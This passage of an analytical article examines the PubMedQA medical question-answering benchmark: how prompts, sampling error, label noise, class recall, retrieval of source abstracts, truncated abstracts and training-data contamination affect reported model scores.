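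GPT-6 Sol scored slightly lower than Flan-PaLM had almost four years earlier. Over the same period, scores on medical exam questions rose substantially. Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on MedQA, and GPT-6 Sol correctly answered 94.6% of the answerable questions in MetaMedQA, a modified version of the same exam set.

### How much the prompt matters

Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored differently on PubMedQA depending on the prompt, which is the text a model receives along with the question, such as instructions and worked examples. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* gives results for five ways of prompting the same model.

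| Method | Responses per question | Accuracy | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step examples, then a vote | 11 | 74.0% | 370 |
| Ensemble refinement | 44 | 75.0% | 375 |
| Five plain examples | 1 | 79.2% | 396 |
| Tuned prompt | 1 | 79.8% | 399 |
| Tuned prompt, then a vote | 11 | 81.8% | 409 |

In ensemble refinement, the model writes 11 explanations with answers, reads them all, and then writes 33 new answers. The most common of these is its final answer. This was Google's best general method for exam questions, and its score of 75.0% was the main PubMedQA result until the team worked on the prompt. The final score was 81.8%, which is 6.8 points higher, or 34 more correct answers.

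The team suggested that the model scored only 75.0% because its medical training included no PubMedQA questions. That can't be the main reason, because the same model then reached 79.8% with a different prompt and no further training.

The tuned prompt defines when to answer yes, no or maybe, and repeats the definition before each example. Google's team properly developed it on PubMedQA's development questions rather than its test questions. But it produced only three more correct answers than a prompt with five plain examples. Most of the improvement over 75.0% came from dropping the step-by-step format, and the vote added another ten correct answers.

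Step-by-step prompting usually helps with problems that take several steps, and it raised Med-PaLM 2's MedQA score from 79.7% to 83.7%. On PubMedQA, the model got 26 fewer questions right with it than with plain examples. The prompt's examples may partly explain the drop. It contains three research questions (on meropenem, family meetings and smear tests), and the answer to all three is no. The explanation given for each is the original paper's conclusion, so none shows how to get from the numbers to an answer. Google published no results by answer class, so readers can't check whether the model started to answer "no" too often.

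Bad examples are probably not the whole explanation, because newer models also gain little from reasoning on this test. *Medmarks* ran OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More effort improved scores on all but two benchmarks, PubMedQA and a test of recognising when "none of the above" is correct. GPT-6 Sol scored 78.2% with reasoning and 76.6% without, a difference of eight questions that could easily be chance.

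*Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested several 2023 models with different numbers of examples.

| Model | No examples | One example | Five examples | Trained on PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.8% | 71.0% | 75.8% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.6% | 46.0% | 69.2% | – |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 55.2% | 26.6% | 60.0% | 80.4% |

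With five examples, GPT-4 scored within three questions of the 75.2% in Google's comparison, so independent teams can reproduce a score if they use a similar format. Without examples, it scored 13 points lower. LLaMA 2, an open model from Meta, scored 55.2%, exactly the majority baseline. Adding a single example lowered its score to below the 33% expected from blind guessing.

After training on PubMedQA's training questions, the same LLaMA model beat every GPT-4 result in the table. A few hundred questions are unlikely to have taught it much medicine or statistics. It more likely learned the answer format and the annotators' conventions, such as answering "no" when a trial finds no significant difference.

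### Which advances exceed sampling error

A test of 500 questions is a sample of all the questions that someone could have taken from PubMed, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. For a model with accuracy p on n questions, the standard error is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. At 80% accuracy, that is 3.5 points on 500 questions and 2.5 points on 1,000.

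When two models answer the same questions, only the questions that exactly one of them gets right help determine which model is better. If there are d such questions, a lead must be larger than about 2 × √d questions to be unlikely to arise by chance.

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho put the difference between Jev and GPT-6 Sol at 0.2 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 2.6. The width of that interval implies that the two models differed on about 37 questions, so a lead would have had to be about 12 questions, or 2.4 points, to be statistically significant. The models that Li compared differed on more questions, so a significant lead had to be about 3.2 to 3.6 points.

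| Comparison | Gap in points | Gap in questions | More than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM over BioBERT | 10.9 | 55 | yes |
| Med-PaLM 2 (best prompt) over GPT-4 | 6.6 | 33 | yes |
| Med-PaLM 2 over GPT-4, five examples each | 4.0 | 20 | unclear |
| Med-PaLM 2 (best prompt) over GPT-6 Sol | 3.6 | 18 | unclear |
| BioGPT-Large over Flan-PaLM | 2.0 | 10 | no |
| Med-PaLM 2 (best prompt) over BioGPT-Large | 0.8 | 4 | no |

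Google described 81.8% as the best result to date, a lead of four questions, though it cautioned that the test set is small. The only clear advance on the benchmark was from the small models of 2019 to the large ones of 2022. Med-PaLM 2's lead over GPT-4 is also larger than chance would explain, but the comparison is between Google's best of five methods and a single GPT-4 prompt.

Record scores are also biased upwards because developers tend to publish their best result. If a dozen models with a true accuracy of 79% each answered their own random set of 500 questions, the best of them would score about 82% on average. Scores vary less when the models all answer the same 500 questions, but the highest will still usually be above that model's true accuracy.

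Li notes that the same 500 questions had already been used to evaluate every earlier version of the model, and therefore does not treat the 79.6% score as confirming anything.

Differences in set-up can change a model's score by several points. BioGPT-Large, a biomedical language model trained further on PubMedQA, scored 81.0% according to its developers. When Li ran it on the same 500 questions, it scored 75.2%, or 29 fewer right answers. The gap is not due to sampling error, because the model and the questions were the same. Li could not retrieve the model's original settings and used substitutes, so the lower score may understate what the model can do. Anyone who compares a new model with the published 81.0% may be using a baseline that is hard to reproduce.

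### 500 questions or 1,000

Google, *Medmarks*, Li, and Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho all use PubMedQA's official 500 test questions, but MedHELM, a large collection of medical tests from Stanford, does not. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM PubMedQA*, which publishes 13 models' results on each question, describes a set of 1,000 questions but also lists 1,500 items.

The confusion probably comes from a copy of Jin and colleagues' dataset on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. This copy wrongly presents all 1,000 questions as the test set, according to the documentation of Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmark programs hosted by the UK's AI Security Institute. The Inspect Evals program for the dataset therefore selects the correct 500 by their PubMed numbers. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 74.8% on those 500 questions, with a standard error of 1.9 points.

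Using all 1,000 questions narrows the interval by about a point either way, but it makes the scores hard to compare with others for several reasons:

- **Training questions.** A model that had memorised the 500 development questions and was right on 80% of the real test would score 90% on the full set.
- **Examples.** Testers often take the worked examples in their prompts from the training half. If they then test on all 1,000, the model has already seen the answers to some of the questions.
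- **Luck.** Even for a model that never saw any of the questions, the two halves will not be equally difficult. For a model with 80% accuracy, the score on 1,000 questions and the score on the official 500 can easily differ by up to 2.5 points.

The two halves contain the same number of questions with each answer (yes, no or maybe), so the majority baseline is the same on both.

MedHELM's 13 models can be compared with each other because they all answered the same questions. Their scores should not go in the same table as those above, because a leaderboard that mixes them can easily rank models in the wrong order.

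### Accuracy by class

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho also report how often the models recognised each answer. The table gives Jev's results.

| Recorded answer | Questions | Jev right | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 276 | 235 | 85.1% |
| no | 169 | 142 | 84.0% |
| maybe | 55 | 15 | 27.3% |
| All | 500 | 392 | 78.4% |

GPT-6 Sol's recall on "maybe" was 25.5%, or 14 of the 55 questions. It answered 377 of the "yes" and "no" questions correctly, as many as Jev. With only 55 questions, recall on "maybe" is a rough measure, and the interval for Jev runs from about 17% to 40%. Even 40% would be less than half the recall on "yes" and "no".

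Questions whose correct answer is "maybe" make up 11% of the test and account for 37% of Jev's errors and 38% of GPT-6 Sol's. Either model would have scored 86.4% if it had answered all of them correctly.

The prompt told both models to choose "maybe" if the evidence in the abstract was inconclusive or mixed, so missing instructions don't explain the low recall. Jev often answered "maybe" to the wrong questions. Its macro-F1 of 65.4% is so low that it must have given that answer to at least 20 questions whose recorded answer was yes or no. Jev and the annotators apparently disagreed about which studies are inconclusive, as well as about how many.

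Li does not report recall on "maybe" questions, but the macro-F1 scores give a good indication of it. Li's model has 79.6% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 57.0%. A model with the same accuracy that never answered "maybe" would have a macro-F1 of about 56%, so Li's model can have recognised very few inconclusive studies. The same goes for BioGPT-Large, which scored 75.2% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 54.8% in Li's test.

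This pattern makes sense for a model that learns from PubMedQA's labels. Only about one answer in nine is "maybe", and a model gets the highest expected accuracy by choosing "maybe" only when it assigns that answer a higher probability than both "yes" and "no". When an abstract reports a hedged positive finding, "yes" is usually more likely to be correct.

The medical student who read the same text, and who had helped settle the labels, had a macro-F1 of 72.2% and was clearly better than any of these models at recognising "maybe".

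### Whether the remaining errors are label noise

The developers of Med-PaLM 2 wrote that the remaining failures of their model and other strong models "appear to be largely attributable to label noise". If they were right, a score in the low eighties would be close to the best possible, and the benchmark could no longer measure much improvement. The only evidence they gave alongside the claim was the human accuracy of 78.0%, which could be just as low if the labels were perfect and the questions hard.

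Med-PaLM 2's best run got 91 of the 500 questions wrong. Labeling errors could explain most of these misses only if at least 46 of the recorded answers, about 9%, were wrong. The estimates based on the two annotators' error rates ranged from five wrong labels to 24. Even 24 would account for only about a quarter of the misses, though nobody has measured the real number.

The 2026 results offer some support for the claim. Jev got 108 questions wrong and GPT-6 Sol got 109. On about 37 questions only one of them was wrong, so they missed about 90 of the same questions. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have shared about 24. The two models work very differently, and one of them can reason before it answers, so this overlap suggests that the errors come largely from the questions and labels.

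The models were also very confident in many of their wrong answers. Jev assigned a probability of at least 90% to its answer on 384 questions and was wrong on 47 of them, while GPT-6 Sol did so on 371 questions and was wrong on 52. Wrong labels would produce errors of this kind, since a model that reads the abstract correctly would be confident in its answer even when the label is wrong.

However, shared and confident errors have other possible causes:

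- **Ambiguity.** Both models may have given a defensible answer that differs from an equally defensible label, as could happen with the family-meetings trial.
- **Missing information.** On questions that the context leaves open, like the one on smear tests, different models will probably make the same natural guess.
- **A shared weakness.** Both models seldom recognise inconclusive evidence. Up to 40 of their 90 or so shared errors could be on maybe questions.

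Models from several developers avoid the undecided option on other benchmarks too, so the evidence for this shared weakness doesn't depend on PubMedQA's labels. MetaMedQA contains 162 questions that nobody can answer, 100 of them about an organ that does not exist. The correct option is "I don't know or cannot answer", which Jev chose for 10.5% of these questions and GPT-6 Sol for 8.6%. In MedEvidence, whose answers come from Cochrane reviews, the models also rarely chose "uncertain effect".

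Prompts can change how often a model chooses an uncertain answer. In an earlier study of MetaMedQA, GPT-4o chose the "I don't know" option for 3.7% of the unanswerable questions with a basic prompt, but for 44% to 52% with prompts warning that some questions might have no answer. A similar warning might raise recall on PubMedQA's "maybe" questions, though it would probably also produce more wrong "maybe" answers.

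Label noise is probably only part of the explanation. Over a third of the recent models' errors are on maybe questions, and some of those labels are doubtful, such as the one for the question on counting follicles. But at most 40 of the shared errors can be on maybe questions, so at least 50 must be on questions labelled yes or no. Physicians who wanted to test Google's claim could start with those questions.

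### Whether the benchmark is saturated

A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores stop rising, so it no longer shows which model is better. *Medmarks* describes MultiMedQA, Google's collection of medical benchmarks, which includes PubMedQA, as mostly saturated because it consists mainly of recall questions that leading models have mastered. That reason does not fit PubMedQA, because PubMedQA supplies the evidence and no model in the table has passed 82% on it. Stanford AIMS Lab lists the MedHELM version of PubMedQA as not saturated.

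The strongest evidence of saturation is that models that perform very differently on other tests now get similar scores on PubMedQA. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho ran Jev and GPT-6 Sol on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Jev | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 78.4% | 78.2% | −0.2 |
| MetaMedQA (exam questions) | 74.8% | 82.7% | 7.9 |
| DiagnosisArena (published cases) | 59.8% | 82.4% | 22.6 |
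| *New England Journal of Medicine* cases (34) | 61.8% | 82.4% | 20.6 |

Jev's developer lists multi-step reasoning and handling numerical data among the model's weaknesses. PubMedQA did not expose these weaknesses, which suggests that it doesn't test either skill heavily. This is probably because most of its abstracts describe their results in words as well as numbers.

Alternatively, the two models may be equally good at understanding a single abstract, and GPT-6 Sol's advantage may come from medical knowledge and from combining many findings about a patient. Both explanations may be true. Either way, a buyer who looked only at PubMedQA would conclude that the two models are interchangeable.

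The benchmark still separates weaker models from stronger ones. LLaMA 2 with five examples scored 60.0%, nearly 20 points below the recent models. In Li's comparison, Li's own model beat BioGPT-Large by 4.4 points (interval 1.4 to 7.8), although the substitute settings may account for part of that lead. Gemma's 3.2-point lead over BioGPT-Large could be due to chance.

Models with the same accuracy can differ in macro-F1. Jev and Gemma 4 both had an accuracy of 78.4%, but Jev's macro-F1 was 65.4% and Gemma's was 58.6%, with an interval of 55.3% to 62.5%. Li's model had the highest accuracy of the 2026 group but the lowest macro-F1, more than eight points below Jev's. The two teams used different prompts, so the figures aren't a controlled comparison, but a gap of this size is a reason to publish both measures.

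Rankings that combine many benchmarks can hide how little information PubMedQA adds. *Medmarks* ranks its 61 models by win rate, the share of other models that a model beats on each benchmark, so a lead of one question counts as much as a lead of 100. *Medmarks* runs PubMedQA three times per model, which reduces the randomness in the answers but not the luck of which 500 questions are in the test. Among models that all score about 78%, many of the wins on PubMedQA will be due to chance, and they still count towards the overall ranking.

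## What happens when the abstract is withheld or changed

The official PubMedQA test supplies the abstract, so a model can answer many of the questions without knowing any medicine. If invented words replaced "statins" and "atrial fibrillation" in the statin item, a careful reader could still answer yes, because the abstract would still show that 16% of one group and 33% of the other had the condition. Without the abstract, a model has to recall the study, guess from what it knows about the subject, or search for evidence.

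PubMedQA* is the version of PubMedQA without the abstracts. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) included it in MIRAGE, a collection of 7,663 questions from five medical datasets, in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. They removed the abstracts from the 500 official test questions and told six models to reason step by step and choose yes, no or maybe. Each model answered once from the question alone and once after reading passages found by a search, 32 by default. *MedCite* and *SEMA-RAG* later ran similar tests on newer models.

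### Answering from the question alone

The table shows accuracy on PubMedQA* for all 14 models. The majority baseline is 55.2%.

| Model | Tested in | No search | With search | Collection searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Xiong and colleagues | 39.6% | 70.6% | PubMed and three others |
| GPT-3.5 | Xiong and colleagues | 36.0% | 67.4% | PubMed and three others |
| Mixtral | Xiong and colleagues | 35.2% | 67.6% | PubMed and three others |
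| Llama 2 70B | Xiong and colleagues | 42.2% | 50.4% | PubMed and three others |
| MEDITRON 70B (medical) | Xiong and colleagues | 53.4% | 56.4% | PubMed and three others |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B (medical) | Xiong and colleagues | 55.8% | 56.0% | PubMed and three others |
| GPT-4o | *MedCite* | 50.6% | 73.8% | PubMed |
| Llama 3 8B | *MedCite* | 55.8% | 70.8% | PubMed |
| UltraMedical (medical) | *MedCite* | 44.8% | 65.0% | PubMed |
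| DeepSeek V3.1 | *SEMA-RAG* | 38.4% | 59.2% | textbooks, StatPearls |
| Kimi K2 | *SEMA-RAG* | 53.6% | 55.8% | textbooks, StatPearls |
| Qwen3 Coder Plus | *SEMA-RAG* | 47.2% | 56.0% | textbooks, StatPearls |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | *SEMA-RAG* | 40.2% | 59.2% | textbooks, StatPearls |
| GLM-4.0 Flash | *SEMA-RAG* | 40.0% | 51.2% | textbooks, StatPearls |

(StatPearls is a collection of reference articles for clinicians.)

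When answering without a search, 12 of the 14 models scored below a program that always answers yes. The other two, PMC-LLaMA and Llama 3, each beat that program by three questions. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results are a poor guide to how current models would score.

The models probably scored lower than a program that knows nothing because they often answered "maybe", which is the correct answer to only 11% of the questions. If GPT-4 had answered "maybe" to a random half of the questions and got 70% of the rest right, it would have scored about 40%, close to its actual score of 39.6%. The instructions in *MedCite* asked for "a definite answer", but "maybe" was still one of the options. Neither *MedCite* nor Xiong and colleagues give a breakdown by answer, so this explanation is a guess. It fits GPT-4o's behaviour on MedHallu, where the model gave a definite verdict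 on only about a third of the questions when it had no abstract and could say "not sure".

Without the abstract, "maybe" is a sensible answer to many of the questions. A gynaecologist who hasn't read the study on abnormal smear tests can't know whether adherence among its 243 women differed by follow-up recommendation. Someone who knows the field well may even do worse on some items, because the recorded answer follows one study and the wider literature may support a different answer, as it does for statins.

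Closed-book accuracy on PubMedQA is a poor way to rank models. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o by 5.2 points, but on BioASQ's yes/no questions, also without a search, GPT-4o beat Llama 3 by 87.7% to 72.1%.

Xiong and colleagues cite the closed-book scores of MEDITRON and PMC-LLaMA as a case of medical training giving a model an advantage over GPT-4. But GPT-4 beat both models on BioASQ and on all three exam-based sets in MIRAGE. PMC-LLaMA's accuracy also hardly changed when it had 32 passages to read. A model that answers yes to nearly every question, whatever it reads, would produce the same scores.

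### When the search returns the source article

Searching PubMed raised GPT-4's accuracy by 31 points and GPT-4o's by 23. To see where such gains come from, Xiong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 search different collections. They tried six search methods on each collection, so the table gives a range for each.

| Collection searched | PubMedQA* | BioASQ yes/no |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 74.3% |
| PubMed abstracts | 54.8–69.0% | 75.7–88.5% |
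| StatPearls | 23.2–30.6% | 57.8–61.2% |
| Medical textbooks | 25.6–31.0% | 55.5–61.3% |
| Wikipedia | 22.2–31.0% | 66.8–76.2% |
| All four together | 55.8–67.8% | 73.1–90.3% |

On PubMedQA*, searching helped only when it included PubMed. With any of the other three collections, GPT-3.5 did worse than with no search, and worse than random guessing.

PubMed helps so much because it contains the answers. Each question is the title of a paper, so searching for the question usually finds that paper. In MIRAGE, the source abstract was the first result for 79.6% of the questions, or about 398 of 500. The collection stores each PubMed abstract in one piece, including its conclusion, so a system that finds the abstract can read the result instead of working it out. The test was meant to be harder than the official one, but it has become the reasoning-free setting with a very easy search added.

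The effect of adding more passages supports this explanation. GPT-3.5 did well on PubMedQA* with just the first search result, and its accuracy fell as Xiong and colleagues added more passages. On BioASQ, accuracy kept rising as passages were added, probably because the evidence for those questions is spread over several papers.

Developers of such systems know that abstracts contain conclusions and often count this as an advantage. *Improving Health Question Answering with Reliable and Time-Aware Evidence Retrieval* (2024) searched 20.6 million PubMed abstracts instead of full articles because abstracts "often already include a verdict on their main research hypothesis". That is a good reason for a doctor to search abstracts, but it also means that results on PubMedQA* need careful reading.

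At the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Ceresa, Bertolini and colleagues (2025) selected 100 PubMedQA items for *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation for Health Documents* and kept the 88 whose papers were freely available. The system searched only those 88 papers, which included the one each question came from, and could read them in full. The best of the five search methods had an average precision of 0.85 on yes/no answers. The test was meant to measure whether the software can find and use a document, and it is weak evidence about medical reasoning. The 0.85 is also hard to judge without the share of yes answers among the 88, since yes answers make up 55% of PQA-L and 93% of PQA-A.

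Even with the conclusion in view, GPT-4 with search answered only 70.6% of the test questions correctly, compared with 90.4% for the medical student who read the conclusions. One reason is that the source abstract was not the first result for a fifth of the questions. Another is that the other 31 passages can distract a model or report different findings. MIRAGE also allows no worked examples, and these raised GPT-4's score by 13 points when Chen and colleagues supplied the abstract directly. Some models handled long inputs badly. UltraMedical's score fell from 65.0% to 53.6% when its instructions also asked for citations, which *MedCite* attributes to the model's training on short texts.

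The *SEMA-RAG* experiments search textbooks and StatPearls, which do not contain the source abstracts, so the system cannot retrieve them. It uses three copies of the same model with different instructions. The first turns the question into a search query, the second searches and decides whether to search again, and the third weighs the evidence and answers. The system scored highest with DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 59.2% each. The 95% interval for that score is about 55% to 63.5%, so the system may be no better than always answering yes.

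Some models still gained a lot over no search, with DeepSeek V3.1 up 20.8 points and Gemini up 19.0. Both had started far below the baseline. They may have learned something about the topic from the textbooks, or the extra steps may have led them to answer yes or no more often. Accuracy can't show which explanation is right without counts of each answer. A simple search of the same collections changed the five models' scores by between −3.4 and +4.8 points, so the passages alone made little difference. When the developers removed the repeated searching from their system, DeepSeek's score dropped from 59.2% to 50.8%.

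Letting a system search PubMed is defensible, because a search tool should find the paper that answers a doctor's question. But doctors rarely type a paper's title word for word, so a search test with rephrased questions would be closer to real use. Reporting how often the system finds the source paper, alongside accuracy, would also be useful.

To test reasoning instead, developers could use the PubMed numbers that Jin and colleagues publish to delete the source articles from the collection. The system would then have to answer from other studies, and the recorded label would be a less reliable guide to the correct answer, as the statin question shows.

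### BioASQ with and without the experts' evidence

BioASQ makes a similar comparison every year between Phase B, which gives systems the experts' evidence, and Phase A+, which requires them to find their own. Finding a paper's conclusion on PubMed is not a problem in Phase A+, because BioASQ's experts write questions that published conclusions can answer.

For 2026, Nentidis and colleagues report these top macro-F1 scores on yes/no questions.

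| Batch | Yes/no questions | With expert evidence (B) | Without it (A+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 21 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| 3 | 11 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.000 | 0.935 |

A single wrong answer would produce the two lower scores if, for example, 14 of the 21 questions in batch 2 had one answer, 7 had the other, and a system got one of the 14 wrong.

- In the larger class, precision is 13/13 and recall is 13/14, so F1 is 26/27, or 0.963.
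- In the smaller class, precision is 7/8 and recall is 7/7, so F1 is 14/15, or 0.933.
- The average of the two is 0.948.

In batch 4, a split of 10 and 6 with one error in the larger class gives F1 scores of 0.947 and 0.923, which average 0.935. The overview does not give the real splits, and other splits fit too. In batch 2, for example, a split of 13 and 8 with one error in the smaller class also gives 0.948.

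On this reading, the best submissions without expert evidence missed two of the year's 65 yes/no questions, and the best with it missed none. This difference could easily be chance. These totals combine the top scores from each batch, which may come from different systems. Phase A+ drew 241 submissions, about 60 per batch. A system that answers 90% of questions correctly has a 31% chance of getting all 11 questions in batch 3 right, so a perfect score is unsurprising with that many entries. The scores were also preliminary.

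The 2025 challenge, with 82 yes/no questions, had a similar outcome. Nentidis and colleagues wrote in its overview that the top yes/no scores in Phase A+ were "very close" to those in Phase B, and attributed this to the growing ability of language models to answer such questions without the experts' material.

The benefit of expert evidence is clearer for other question types. List questions ask for all the members of a set, which takes more specific information than choosing between yes and no. In 2026, the top F1 on these questions averaged 0.50 across the four batches with the evidence and 0.36 without it. Factoid questions are scored by how high a system ranks the right name among its guesses, and the top scores averaged 0.52 with the evidence and 0.45 without it.

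It is harder to tell where the systems got their yes/no answers. The best systems in 2026 were poor at finding the articles that the experts had listed, with top scores between 0.21 and 0.28 on a scale where 1 means ranking all of those articles first. They may have found other articles that support the same answers, as BioASQ's second experts did in the early years, or the models may have already learned the answers in training.

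Experiments without search suggest that models can answer many of the questions from memory. On the 618 BioASQ yes/no questions in MIRAGE, GPT-4 scored 84.3% without search and 92.6% with it. In one of the *MedCite* experiments, searching PubMed raised Llama 3's accuracy by 11 points, and supplying the documents chosen by experts raised it by 23, to 94.3%. A better search could have added the other 12 points.

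Given the same instructions and no evidence, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on BioASQ and 39.6% on PubMedQA*. Part of the gap comes from BioASQ having two answer options and PubMedQA* three. Much of the rest is probably because a model can learn BioASQ's widely accepted answers from many articles and textbooks, while the finding behind a PubMedQA question may appear in only one abstract.

### Shortened abstracts

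Removing only part of the abstract shows which part a model needs. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) did this in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, using the 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of MedGemma, Google's open medical model. They asked for one-word answers to all 1,000 expert-labelled questions, for which the majority baseline is also 55.2%. They tested the 27-billion version on only some of the conditions.

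| What the model read besides the question | 4 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.5% | 31.0% |
| The whole abstract | 45.8% | 38.2% |
| First half of the words | 13.8% | 23.4% |
| First quarter of the words | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Middle half of the words | 33.9% | – |
| Last half of the words | 44.5% | – |
| Background sentences | 28.9% | 19.8% |
| Results sentences | 41.9% | 40.0% |
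| The five sentences that share most words with the question | 40.1% | – |

The smaller model did almost as well with the last half of the abstract as with all of it, and did worse with the first half than with no abstract. This is to be expected, because an abstract starts with background and methods and ends with results.

Sadanandan and Behzadan draw the opposite conclusion in their discussion, writing that the model depends on the opening of the abstract and that losing the end does little harm. They advise developers to shorten texts from the end. But their methods section and results table both list the condition with 44.5% as the one that kept the final half. The scores for background and results sentences also fit the table. If the table is right, developers who follow the advice will cut off the results.

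They also conclude that a partial abstract "actively misleads" the model, but the score of 13.8% has another possible explanation. A program that always answered "maybe" would score 11.0%, so the smaller model may have answered "maybe" to most questions when it saw the background and methods but no results. That would be the right response to an incomplete abstract, even though it is usually marked wrong.

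Even with the whole abstract, both versions of MedGemma did worse than a program that always answers yes, and the larger version did worse than the smaller one. Chen and colleagues got 55.2% from the much older LLaMA 2 without giving it any examples. Something in the set-up probably held MedGemma back, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the scores.

The evidence on reordering is less direct, because Sadanandan and Behzadan shuffled the answer options of 4,183 MedMCQA exam questions rather than the text of abstracts. The smaller model changed its answer on 57.8% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 27.3%. It tended to choose option A, wherever the right answer was. This could matter for PubMedQA too, since the prompts in *MedCite* make the model pick a letter. If "yes" is always option A, a bias toward the first letter would look like a bias toward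 "yes".

Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was more accurate when the source abstract came near the beginning or end of the passages than when it came in the middle. They used the abstract's rank in the search results as its position rather than moving it themselves, and questions whose source is hard to find may also be harder to answer. The source usually ranked first, so the results for other positions are based on relatively few questions.

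### Whether models follow the text or their memory

In the search experiments, models changed many of their answers when they had something to read. GPT-4o's accuracy on PubMedQA* rose from 50.6% to 73.8% with a PubMed search, so at least 116 of its 500 answers changed.

Models also follow text that doesn't help them. On BioASQ, GPT-3.5 answered 74.3% of the questions correctly from memory, but only 55.5% to 61.3% after reading textbook passages. If it had ignored passages that didn't answer the question, its accuracy would have stayed about the same. BioASQ has no "maybe" option, so the model can't have lost accuracy by choosing it. It may have answered "no" when the passages didn't support a "yes".

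Stronger models still do this, but less. GPT-4's accuracy fell on all three exam-based sets in MIRAGE when it searched before answering. The largest drop was on MedMCQA, from 69.9% to 66.7%, or about 135 fewer correct answers.

Incorrect text is a harder case than irrelevant text. Sadanandan and Behzadan cite *ClashEval* (2024), a test in which incorrect passages misled models. *CLEAR* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) cites an analysis in which a model's memory and the retrieved text disagreed in 19.2% of cases. Memory was right in 47.4% of those conflicts and the text in 52.6%, so always trusting the text in a conflict would be only slightly more accurate than always trusting memory.

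Wang and colleagues built a system for this problem that answers each question from memory, from a fixed collection of documents and from a live search, and compares the three answers. When the first two agree but the live search contradicts them, the system accepts the new evidence only if it addresses the question directly, comes from a credible source, explicitly supports its conclusion and explains why the other answer is less appropriate. If the conflict remains, the system searches again on the disputed point. The gains were largest where the model had done badly from memory or with an ordinary search, and extra searching did not reliably help where it already did well from memory.

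Caution about the supplied abstract could lower a model's score on the official PubMedQA test, because each label is based on that abstract even where better studies contradict it.

None of the experiments above put a false result into a PubMedQA abstract, which would be the most direct way to tell whether a model uses the abstract or answers from memory. A tester could easily do this with the statin abstract by swapping the two percentages, reversing the phrase "significantly lower", or both.

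| Version of the abstract | Answer from the figures | Answer from the wording | Answer from memory of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | yes |
| Figures and wording reversed | no | no | yes |
| Only the figures reversed | no | yes | yes |

A yes to the original abstract doesn't show which of the three ways the model used to reach it. A model that still answers yes when everything is reversed is relying on memory or on a general expectation that statins help. In the last version, the words and the numbers contradict each other, and a model that answers yes to it but no to the fully reversed one is relying on the words and ignoring the numbers.

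## Searches for test questions in training data

A model that has memorized a paper can answer the PubMedQA question about it without interpreting the results. Developers can check for this by searching the training data for the test questions. Outsiders rarely have access to that data, so they can usually only test the finished model for signs that it was trained on the questions. Either way, the meaning of a positive result depends on which part of an item the model was trained on.

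### Four kinds of exposure

| Exposure | What the model has seen | Possible help on the official test |
|---|---|---|
| Context exposure | the abstract's background, methods and results | very little, because the test supplies the same text |
| Conclusion exposure | the abstract with its conclusion | the model may remember the finding that the test withholds |
| Label exposure | the question with its recorded answer | the model may remember the answer, including a debatable one |
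| Item training | the labelled questions, as exercises that it practised answering | the same, but stronger, because training rewards the recorded answer |

The question about counting follicles before fertility treatment illustrates the difference. A model that remembers the paper's conclusion will answer "yes", but the recorded answer is "maybe". Only a model that has seen the label has a particular reason to give that answer.

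Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, similarly distinguish leaks of a test's text from leaks of the text together with its labels. They also cite research in which models memorised test material without scoring any better as a result. Finding a test item in the training data therefore doesn't show that it changed the score.

Training on PubMedQA's development questions counts as contamination only if a tester later scores the model on all 1,000 questions.

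### Why benchmarks made from public papers can't avoid exposure

PubMed shows each abstract in full, so a model trained on its pages has usually been trained on the context and the conclusion together. PubMedQA leaves the conclusion out of its test, but the conclusion still appears on PubMed, on the journal's website and in later reviews that report the finding. BioASQ has the same problem because its experts answer questions from published abstracts.

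BioASQ is partly intended to test knowledge learned from the literature, such as which virus causes mononucleosis, because that knowledge is useful. PubMedQA's official test is supposed to measure how well a model interprets results, but a model that remembers a paper's conclusion can answer without interpreting them.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to keep this material out of their training data in *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*. They further trained two existing models on PubMed abstracts and on full articles from PubMed Central, the National Library of Medicine's free archive, after applying three filters to a pool of about 30 million documents.

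| Filter | Documents removed | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Source articles of PubMedQA or BioASQ, found by their identification numbers | 298,142 | 0.99% |
| Other documents that share 13 consecutive words with any test item | 412,905 | 1.37% |
| Near-duplicates | 96,318 | 0.32% |
| Total | 807,365 | 2.68% |

The second filter removed more documents than the first, even though the source articles were already excluded. Some of these documents may quote or republish a source article, but many probably only share a stock phrase with it, since medical papers describe their methods and statistics in similar words. Matching on short passages therefore produces false positives. It also misses reviews that paraphrase a finding.

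Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.2% on PubMedQA before this round of training. Its score rose to 81.5% after training on text that Zhao and colleagues' method selected from a filtered pool, and to 78.1% after training on text selected at random from the same pool. Each score has a standard error of 1.9 points. Because of the filtering, this round of training can't have raised the scores by including the source articles. Every run used the filtered pool, so the results don't show how much those articles would have added. The filters also didn't affect the original Llama model, which Meta had already trained on data it has not published.

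### Labels in collections of training tasks

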